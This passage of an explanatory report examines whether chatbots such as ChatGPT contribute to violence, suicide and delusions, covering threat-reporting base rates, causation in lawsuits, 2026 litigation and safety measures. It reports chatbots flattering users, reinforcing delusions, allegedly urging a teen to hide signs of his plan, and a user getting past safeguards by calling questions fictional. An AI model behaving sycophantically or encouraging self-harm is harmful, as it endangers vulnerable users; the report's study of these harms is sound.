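$$P(\text{planning}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack. The software flags 90 percent of these people and one in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the real ones.

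| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 108 | About 120,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred after review | 97 | About 1,200 | About 1 in 13 |

Even with very accurate software and careful reviewers, 12 of every 13 people reported to the police would not be planning an attack, and 23 people who were planning one would go undetected.

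If the company lowered its threshold so that reviewers passed on 95 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false alarms, they would refer about five more planners and 4,800 more people who weren't planning anything. That is nearly 900 extra mistaken reports for each extra planner. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report. A conversation with a trained officer might be acceptable if it prevents a school shooting, but an armed police raid on someone in a mental health crisis could itself lead to a death.

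Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and the police have often responded badly to genuine reports. OpenAI has also cited the distress an unnecessary police visit could cause a family. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) cautions that automatic reporting of violent conversations is more complicated than it sounds.

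Scanning for threats affects the privacy even of people who write nothing about violence, because a company must scan everyone's conversations, which are often very personal, to find the few it wants to report. Since August 2025, OpenAI's published policy has been to consider reporting imminent threats against other people, but not to report users who might harm themselves. These two groups are hard to separate because many mass shooters are suicidal, and Ikner's logs contained both suicidal thoughts and questions about shootings.

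Reporting could also stop people from confiding. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a visit from the police might say nothing, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, and lose the chance to be told to get help. Van Rootselaar's case is a partial counterexample, because she kept using ChatGPT after it allegedly told her that companies have to report credible threats of mass violence, and even after the ban. But she seems to have been unusually determined, and a frightened person who has never planned anything might react differently.

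Sending difficult cases to a trained threat assessment team would avoid some of these problems. The team can ask a school, an employer or a family what else they have noticed, whereas OpenAI's reviewers usually know only what the user typed. According to CIPPIC, officials in Canada's talks with OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. This would probably reduce unnecessary police visits, but more people would see private conversations.

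A threshold can't help with conversations that the company doesn't review. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these plans for safety but rarely sees the conversations. An industry source told Mother Jones that this was often "a total blind spot". Most of the half-dozen threat cases that the anonymous specialist described involved a risk of violence at work.

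## How a chatbot's part in a harm is established

Establishing that a chatbot's answer led to an injury requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the answer, which nobody can observe.

### Without the chatbot, or with a better one

Lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred *but for* the chatbot. The answer can depend on whether they compare what happened with having no chatbot or with getting a better answer from it. If the man with bromide poisoning had never used ChatGPT, he might have found the same substitution through a search engine. If ChatGPT had told him that bromide was poisonous, he probably wouldn't have taken it. Plaintiffs usually claim that a chatbot should have been safer, not that it shouldn't exist, so the comparison with a better answer tends to matter more in court.

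Phoenix Ikner could have learned about firearms elsewhere, so the shooting at Florida State University might have happened in much the same way without ChatGPT. It might have made more difference if ChatGPT had objected or OpenAI had alerted someone.

Spending too much time with a chatbot can also do harm, whatever the chatbot says. Someone who types to one for 14 hours a day, as the man in Readfield, Maine, reportedly did, loses sleep and time with other people even if the replies are sensible. If that made him worse, a limit on his hours might have helped where better answers would not.

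California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed more than trivially. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Juries can also divide responsibility by percentage, so a company could owe part of the damages for a death that was mostly due to other causes.

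### Other explanations for the same events

Existing illness is the most common alternative explanation. It is more convincing when the person had similar episodes before using a chatbot than when the harm was of a new kind. Stein-Erik Soelberg's history of drinking and suicide attempts explains his suicide better than his killing of his mother. Illness is also a limited defense in court. Under a long-standing rule of injury law, a company can't escape liability just because a healthier user would have been unharmed.

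Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of illness. People in a manic episode talk more and sleep less, so they may send more messages because they are already ill. Timestamps can help show which came first. If strange beliefs and messages at four in the morning appear before the rise in use, the illness probably did. But a sleepless night can lead to a longer conversation, which keeps the person awake another night, so the illness and the heavy use may each make the other worse.

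Both sides can find plenty to quote in a long chat log. Bowen Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week, or roughly 39,000 replies a year if half of them were ChatGPT's. If only one reply in 100 were dangerous, her lawyers would have 390 to choose from, and OpenAI would have more than 38,000 others. A fairer method would be to have people read the whole log, or a random sample of it, and grade the replies without knowing the outcome.

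Journalists and police now look for chatbot use after a killing. Investigators search the suspect's phone, and the press will report a conversation with ChatGPT but not an evening spent watching television. Nobody reports an attack that someone abandoned because a chatbot talked them out of it. Chatbots also have more than a billion users, so many killers will have used one even if it had no effect on them.

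### How many killers would be users by coincidence

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the global homicide rate at 5.8 victims per 100,000 people in 2021. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. If they kill as often as the average person, we should expect

$$1.2\text{ billion} \times \frac{5.8}{100{,}000} \approx 69{,}600$$

killings a year by people who use ChatGPT, or about 1,340 a week.

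This estimate assumes that each killing has one killer and one victim, that the 2021 rate still holds, and that OpenAI's figure counts individual people using ChatGPT. It also assumes that users are as likely to kill as the average person, which is the least safe assumption because more of them may live in richer and safer countries. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, typical of much of western Europe, the total would be 12,000 a year. Both figures are far larger than the number of killings that anyone has publicly linked to a chatbot.

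A killer's use of ChatGPT is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the killing. But the calculation doesn't rule out that ChatGPT causes some killings. If it caused 1 percent of the 69,600, or about 700 deaths a year, nobody would notice them in the total, and nobody would notice any killings it prevented either.

A more relevant comparison would include only users who seem seriously unwell. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those rates meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If the rates haven't changed, 1.2 billion users would include about 840,000 and 1.8 million.

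| Group of users | Assumed killings per 100,000 a year | Killings a year by coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 5.8 | 69,600 |
| All weekly users, if they live mostly in safer countries | 1 | 12,000 |
| Those showing signs of psychosis or mania that week | 5.8 | 49 |
| The same group, if ten times as likely to kill | 58 | 490 |

The tenfold increase is invented, but people with untreated psychosis do have a higher risk of violence than average. Dozens or hundreds of killers a year might therefore have had recent conversations with ChatGPT that looked psychotic, even if ChatGPT influenced none of them.

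OpenAI's estimates also don't show that ChatGPT makes people ill. About 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 1.2 billion average people would include about 4 million with the illness. A weekly figure of 840,000 is unsurprising, especially as many people with schizophrenia have no obvious symptoms in a given week. Small detection errors could also distort the estimates because they concern something so rare. If the detection method wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, most of the 0.07 percent would be false alarms.

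### Evidence that would go beyond coincidence

The most persuasive evidence in an individual case is a detail that the person could have got only from the chatbot. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly drove to a storage site near Miami's airport to meet a truck carrying a robot. If, according to the logs, Gemini invented the truck and named the place before he did, then its words guided him that day, though he might have become ill without them.

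Most details that suggest a chatbot's influence have more than one possible source. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026, and his father is suing OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the boy had written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. His father counted the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for flourishing, 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. The idea could have come from ChatGPT, as the count suggests, or from a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. According to the lawsuit, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned the book.

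For a whole population, researchers would compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't, including people with the same illnesses. If the users came to harm *R* times as often, and the groups were otherwise alike, the share of the users' harms due to chatbots would be

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

When *R* is 1.5, this is a third, and when *R* is 2, it is half. Above 2, a typical case is more likely than not to be due to the exposure, which is why some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk in lawsuits over toxic substances. Researchers have not yet measured *R* for chatbots and violence. In an individual case, the chat log may also contain evidence that makes the case stronger or weaker than the average.

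Changes to a model offer another way to test whether a chatbot contributes to harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o lasted only a few days in April 2025, and people didn't choose to receive it because they were ill. A rise in harm over those days would be hard to blame on the kind of people who use ChatGPT. However, killings are too rare for this test. We would expect the 500 million weekly users of the time to commit about 320 in four days, and chance could easily move that number by 35, so a 10 percent increase couldn't be detected even with worldwide data on killers' chatbot use. Psychiatric admissions are far more common and would be a better measure.

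Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a reaction also check whether the problem stops when the patient stops taking it and returns when they start again. A similar pattern occurred in a patient described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic treatment, then had another episode about three months later, after she resumed intensive use of the chatbot. But she had also slept too little before both episodes and was taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The chatbot log is strong evidence that the chatbot's replies supported her belief, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the stimulant and the lost sleep.

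### What doctors have found in groups of patients

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people in hospital that year with psychosis connected to AI. He did not think AI was the only cause, and pointed to others, such as drug use and lost sleep. The cases came from one doctor's patients, with no comparison group, so they show only that clinicians were seeing such cases.

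Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark systematically searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including stronger delusions. The true number is probably higher, because doctors could record chatbot use only if they asked about it or the patient mentioned it. But the records cannot show how the same patients would have done without a chatbot, and some notes described helpful uses.

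The clinical evidence makes it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions. It is much weaker on whether they cause psychosis in healthy people, and hardly any of it concerns violence.

### What the lawsuits claim

Plaintiffs have mostly relied on long-established injury claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists the Raine family's claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. A *wrongful death* claim lets relatives sue over a death, but they still have to prove an underlying fault.

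| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, even if its maker was careful | The chatbot has to count as a product |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a risk and did not give an adequate warning | A warning has to have been likely to change what the user did |
| Negligence | The company owed the person reasonable care and didn't take it | Courts may find no duty, especially to strangers |
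| Practicing medicine without a license | The chatbot did what the law reserves for licensed doctors | General information is legal, and the breach still has to have caused the harm |

The design claims concern more than individual bad answers. In their petition to bring the first California cases together, the plaintiffs blame stored memories, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, prompts to continue the conversation and round-the-clock availability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, published the petition and cautioned that it is partisan. The petition states flatly that chatbots like ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which goes further than the clinical evidence. This is a claim of *general causation*, meaning that a product can cause a kind of harm.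 Each family would still have to prove *specific causation*, meaning that the product caused the harm in their case.

Mathias Habib's father gave a simple version of the failure-to-warn argument when he said, "If my son knew that there was a risk ..." according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The argument is harder to make for someone who received warnings and carried on, as Sam Nelson did with drugs.

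In four of the first eight California cases, the plaintiffs also use a simpler way to argue negligence, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. Their petition cites the state's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding suicide. Unlike a prosecutor, they would not have to prove such a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

The Nelson, Wan and Winters suits all include the licensing claim. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that Nelson's parents also rely on a California law against implying that an AI system is a licensed health care provider. A dosing schedule for a particular person is closer to what a doctor does than the general information in a medical textbook is. Wan's parents would therefore have a stronger claim on this point than someone who had asked what lamotrigine is for.

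### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability for defects applies to products, so it matters whether ChatGPT is one. OpenAI argues that it is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, as they might over a car without brakes.

A federal appeals court faced a similar question in 1991, in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that faulty software might be one too.

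A chatbot that identifies a mushroom resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts. It expresses information in sentences, but it also uses the user's photograph to produce a result for that person. The publisher in 1991 printed one text for everyone and had no way of learning what a reader was about to eat, but a chatbot could ask.

### The companies' defenses

A company's simplest defense is that the user misused the chatbot. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and tell people not to rely on its answers as their only source. Under California law, misuse is generally a complete defense only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI monitors conversations for self-harm, so it will struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable, but a jury might still assign part of the blame to the user. These arguments do not help a company against claims by victims who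 never used its chatbot.

Companies also invoke free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awarded by courts. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a plaintiff who objects only to their content could lose even if the answers caused harm. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Tiru Chabba's widow has opposed this defense in the Florida State case. American law still allows liability for some speech, such as incitement to imminent violence.

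*Immunity for third-party content* comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from lawsuits over what other people post on them. Social media companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, that it does not apply to these cases "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output." That seems right for text the model composed, but the company would have a stronger defense if its chatbot had only quoted a web page that someone else wrote.

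Finally, a company can deny that it caused the harm or had any duty to prevent it. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The argument is weaker for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's chats.

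### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025, four months after their son's death. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before he died, that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, and that the company did nothing.

OpenAI responded in November that the teenager's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that he had been suicidal for years before using the chatbot and had evaded its warnings. Both sides have the conversations, and much of their dispute is over how to interpret them.

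| What the record reportedly contains | How it can help the family | How it can help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT | ChatGPT had reason to treat him as being at high risk | The main cause existed already |
| More than 100 suggestions to seek help | The software detected the danger and still continued | It tried repeatedly to prevent his death |
| Claims that his questions were about a fictional character | Such a simple excuse should not have worked | He deliberately got around the safeguards |
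| Information from another AI system and a website | Only ChatGPT had become his confidant | He could have learned the same facts without ChatGPT |
| His account of asking people for help | ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother | By his account, they ignored him |

ChatGPT's hundred suggestions to seek help come to about one every two days over roughly seven months of use. Their value depends on what ChatGPT wrote in between. OpenAI's argument is good if ChatGPT suggested help in nearly every conversation about suicide, but poor if the user raised the subject a thousand times.

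OpenAI has a stronger argument about information, because he had other sources for it. The family's best evidence on causation is about whether he could have been rescued. He allegedly wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden, whereas a website would not have replied at all. If the full log supports that account, a better reply might have led his parents to intervene that day, though nobody can know whether they would have seen the sign or whether he would have tried again.

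### The 2025 ruling in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her case. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that the judge rejected the company's free speech argument, but she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, which left the question open for later in the case. She also allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech.

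George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) concludes from the ruling that the chatbot may count as a product. But Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This limit matters for false reassurance. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a statement that a poisonous plant is safe looks more like an idea, unless the plaintiff can trace it to a design choice such as training on users' approval.

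The January 2026 settlements with Character.AI and Google included Garcia's suit. No jury heard the case, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### The litigation in December 2026

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI before one judge and paused them until that judge was assigned. They included *Raine* and the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the estate's executor opposed it. The pause stopped arguments over whether the claims were legally valid.

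The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together without undue delay. By December 1, the number of suits had grown to 33. Published accounts give no trial date.

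Some other courts have issued orders, but on narrower questions. In April, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure to protect the woman who had sued, and required no finding that ChatGPT had caused his behavior. A federal judge also refused to pause a separate suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate while the state case continued. That ruling decided only that the two cases could run at the same time, although Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes it sound like a defeat on the merits.

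Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI when he filed a civil suit on June 1. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned the civil case to Florida state court in September. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports that Uthmeier asked on September 28 for a temporary injunction that would block development of ChatGPT and restrict the company.

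Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with violence as examples. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent investigations.

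The states may have an easier task than the families. Consumer protection law is largely about whether a company misled the public, so a state could win by proving that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it had reason to know otherwise. The state might not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win could therefore change how OpenAI sells its product without settling whether the chatbot caused any deaths.

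No jury has returned a verdict in a case of this kind, and no American court has decided, after hearing the evidence, whether a chatbot's answers caused a death or an injury. No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot is a product, whether its answers are protected speech, whether Section 230 covers them, whether giving someone a dosing plan counts as practicing medicine, or when a company must warn the police about a user.

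## Measures against these harms and what they achieve

Developers and legislators have acted without waiting for court rulings. Retraining the model is the best-supported way to reduce dangerous answers, while trials of on-screen warnings have found small or mixed effects. The first laws on companion chatbots mostly require crisis referrals and reminders, which would have done little to help most of the adults in these cases.

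### Rules for answering a mistaken user

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new version, models should serve what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Honesty includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

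*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's passages on users who may be making a mistake. The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, ChatGPT should have told Bowen Wan that stopping lamotrigine could bring on more seizures and that her doctor needed to know. It is less clear whether it should have written the schedule if she still wanted one. Mowshowitz criticizes the spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

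Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on character and less on rules. Under it, Claude should be honest even when the truth is unwelcome. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to give basic safety information or point to emergency services, even if the business running the chatbot has limited the topics it can discuss.

A written rule is only a goal for training. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026, citing Reuters).

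### Training the model

A model can avoid some false reassurance by saying it doesn't know or asking for more information. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini, so it made far fewer errors but also gave slightly fewer right answers. In Quesma's mushroom test, GPT-6 Astra asked for more evidence every time it misidentified a poisonous species.

Accuracy alone does not prevent sycophancy, because a chatbot can choose which true facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who revise a belief as a chatbot gives them evidence. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made delusional spirals less common, but they still became more frequent as sycophancy increased, even at a level of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

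To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his neighbor is spying on him. Each true fact that fits the suspicion multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the chatbot gives him ten such facts and omits those that point the other way, the odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 1.5^{10}\approx 6.4$$

He now thinks the chance is about 86 percent, although every statement he read was true.

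OpenAI has trained its models on conversations about delusions, suicide and attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports three measures of the effects of an update to GPT-5. In one, clinicians compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's. The other two compare the updated model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in an automated test | Substandard answers in real use |
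|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 27% before, 92% after | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% before, 91% after | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% before, 97% after | About 80% fewer |

The announcement leads with the reductions of 65 to 80 percent in real use, but the clinicians found smaller reductions and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and measured the result, so the automated test partly shows how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. None of these figures measures how many people were injured. Georgetown Law (2025) argues that companies should publish safety data using consistent criteria over time, so the public can judge whether harm is declining.

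Outside tests confirm part of the improvement. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used a language model to play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website for 20 turns and graded each reply. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, including flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice. GPT-5 was only slightly better at helpful behavior such as disagreeing, and the two models referred users to outside help about equally often.

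Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations through the programming interface (API), which most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as on the website and referred users to help one-fortieth as often. The same version tested two months apart gave opposite results. API tests may therefore be a poor guide to the product people use, and their results can go out of date without announcement.

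When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3 percent of the replies scored for it, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6 percent. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 32.3 percent, so part of the improvement reversed an increase that came with GPT-4o. Sycophancy fell less, from 35.5 to about 21 percent, roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level. Long conversations were still a weakness. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

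OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle risky questions. Earlier training mostly taught a model to answer fully or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety rules, and reported in August 2025 that this made answers safer and more useful. Such a model could have answered Sam Nelson's first question about kratom by withholding a dosage but warning him never to mix the drug with alcohol or sedatives. A partial answer can still be dangerous if it includes the wrong information, as when ChatGPT gave Nelson a dosage along with a warning on his last night.

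### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It removed the model again on February 13, 2026. Wan allegedly received her plan for stopping lamotrigine from GPT-4o in January, so if OpenAI had not restored the model, a different one would have answered her.

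When OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth GPT-4o's users liked. It did not give safety as a reason. If ChatGPT had a few hundred million daily users, 0.1 percent would be a few hundred thousand people.

Some users petitioned to keep GPT-4o. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* argued that paying customers should choose their own model and asked for a permanent "Legacy Access" setting. Another petition had more than 13,000 signatures by early February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The objection is reasonable for a novelist who likes a model's style. It is weaker when people value the agreeableness that made the model dangerous to others, and users may not be able to tell which of the two they value.

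Nobody has measured whether retiring GPT-4o reduced injuries. The comparisons with newer models suggest that it reduced harmful answers for people who switched to one of them. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users planned to build their own versions of the model. This was possible because OpenAI kept it available to programmers (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A homemade version could be worse than the one they lost, since GPT-4o behaved worse through the programmers' interface in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

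### Warnings, highlights and links

Changing what appears on the screen is cheaper than retraining a model, but its effect depends on how readers respond. Kim and colleagues found that when a chatbot expresses doubt in words, it helps readers if the answer is wrong but hurts them if the answer is right.

More detailed warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

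Shading the words made people agree with the chatbot more. Scores for each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because examining the scores felt like checking the answer. Both the single score and the step scores reduced people's confidence in their own answers, and no version reliably improved accuracy.

The shading may have failed partly because it measured how probable each word was, not whether the statement was true. The software used a darker red for less probable words. If a model gives "often" and "usually" a probability of about 50 percent each, the software will mark the chosen word as doubtful, although either would mean much the same. A false drug name that fits the sentence well could have no shading. Readers may also have taken the unshaded words as confirmed. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the flaws of current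 uncertainty estimates, so better estimates might produce a better result.

Presenting arguments for and against an answer looks more promising. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, 40.9 percent of the answers that people accepted were wrong when they saw both sides, compared with 47.3 percent when they saw only the answer. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, and the best design depends on how often it is wrong. Compared with a one-sided case for the answer, seeing both sides led people to reject 11.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers but accept 6.3 points fewer of the right ones. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, the gain and loss are equal when

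$$11.1\,(1-a)=6.3\,a$$

This gives *a* ≈ 0.64. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right more than 64 percent of the time, they would make more correct judgments overall with the one-sided version. The two-sided version could still be better for a question about a mushroom, where accepting one wrong answer can be far worse than rejecting several right ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the threshold is very rough.

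The evidence on general disclaimers is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The trial compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words, and answers that only implied a conclusion. The paper suggests that warnings change awareness more easily than behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, calls simple disclaimers potentially effective. Both papers report that making people work harder for an answer did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad.

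*PaperTrail* also cites evidence that links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers while supporting reliance on right ones. But people often don't open the links, and a model can invent a reference. A prompt to check an answer would probably be more useful if it suggested a good place to look. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI tool correlated with more correct answers. This doesn't show that the second tool helped, but one did catch the mistake in the hemlock case.

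OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In its October 2025 announcement, it did not report their effect separately. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but it is unlikely to stop someone who thinks the chatbot needs rescuing.

### Detecting distress and changing models

A safeguard can monitor the conversation and change the answer when the user seems to be in danger. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Delusion* that detecting distress is not enough. They based 30 imaginary users on 40 real cases of delusions that a chatbot had reinforced. Each user became more distressed over 16 turns and eventually mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others. There were two versions of each user, with the same distress but a delusion in only one.

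When researchers told the models to assess distress before replying, the models recognized it almost equally well in conversations with and without a delusion, but some still failed to act on it. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, the small open model OLMo-3-7B referred users to help in 37.2 percent of turns without a delusion but only 8.3 percent with one. Once the model had agreed that self-harm had a spiritual purpose, for example, encouraging self-harm could look like support.

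Aquilina and colleagues then tried several remedies on the four weaker models. Assessing distress first did not reduce agreement with delusions. Checking for a delusion and writing guidance on how to respond did reduce it, but the check was unreliable. One model flagged delusions in 62 percent of the turns that had none, and another missed 80 percent of the turns that had one. Summarizing the conversation before replying made referrals to help less likely, which is a reason for caution about stored notes.

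GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had little need for these remedies because they confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of turns without them. But the test did not include persecutory delusions like Stein-Erik Soelberg's.

OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations to a safer model. Its announcement does not report the effect of routing separately, but the replay test by Moore and colleagues is a fairly close substitute because a new model had to answer partway through a conversation begun by another model. Delusional content appeared in 86.2 percent of the original replies and 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's. The researchers had selected the worst passages, which exaggerates the difference, and real routing also requires software that detects the danger in time.

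Other safeguards bring in another person. Parental controls can't protect adults, and the alerts in ChatGPT for Teens failed in the tests Fowler described. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting users name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert in a severe crisis. That might help someone like Wan, if the software recognized repeated seizures as a crisis. It would be less useful to someone with a persecutory delusion, who may refuse to name anyone or come to fear the person they named. Soelberg lived with his mother, who might have been an obvious choice. Reporting users to the police has more serious drawbacks and produces many more false alarms.

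### Laws on companion chatbots and medical advice

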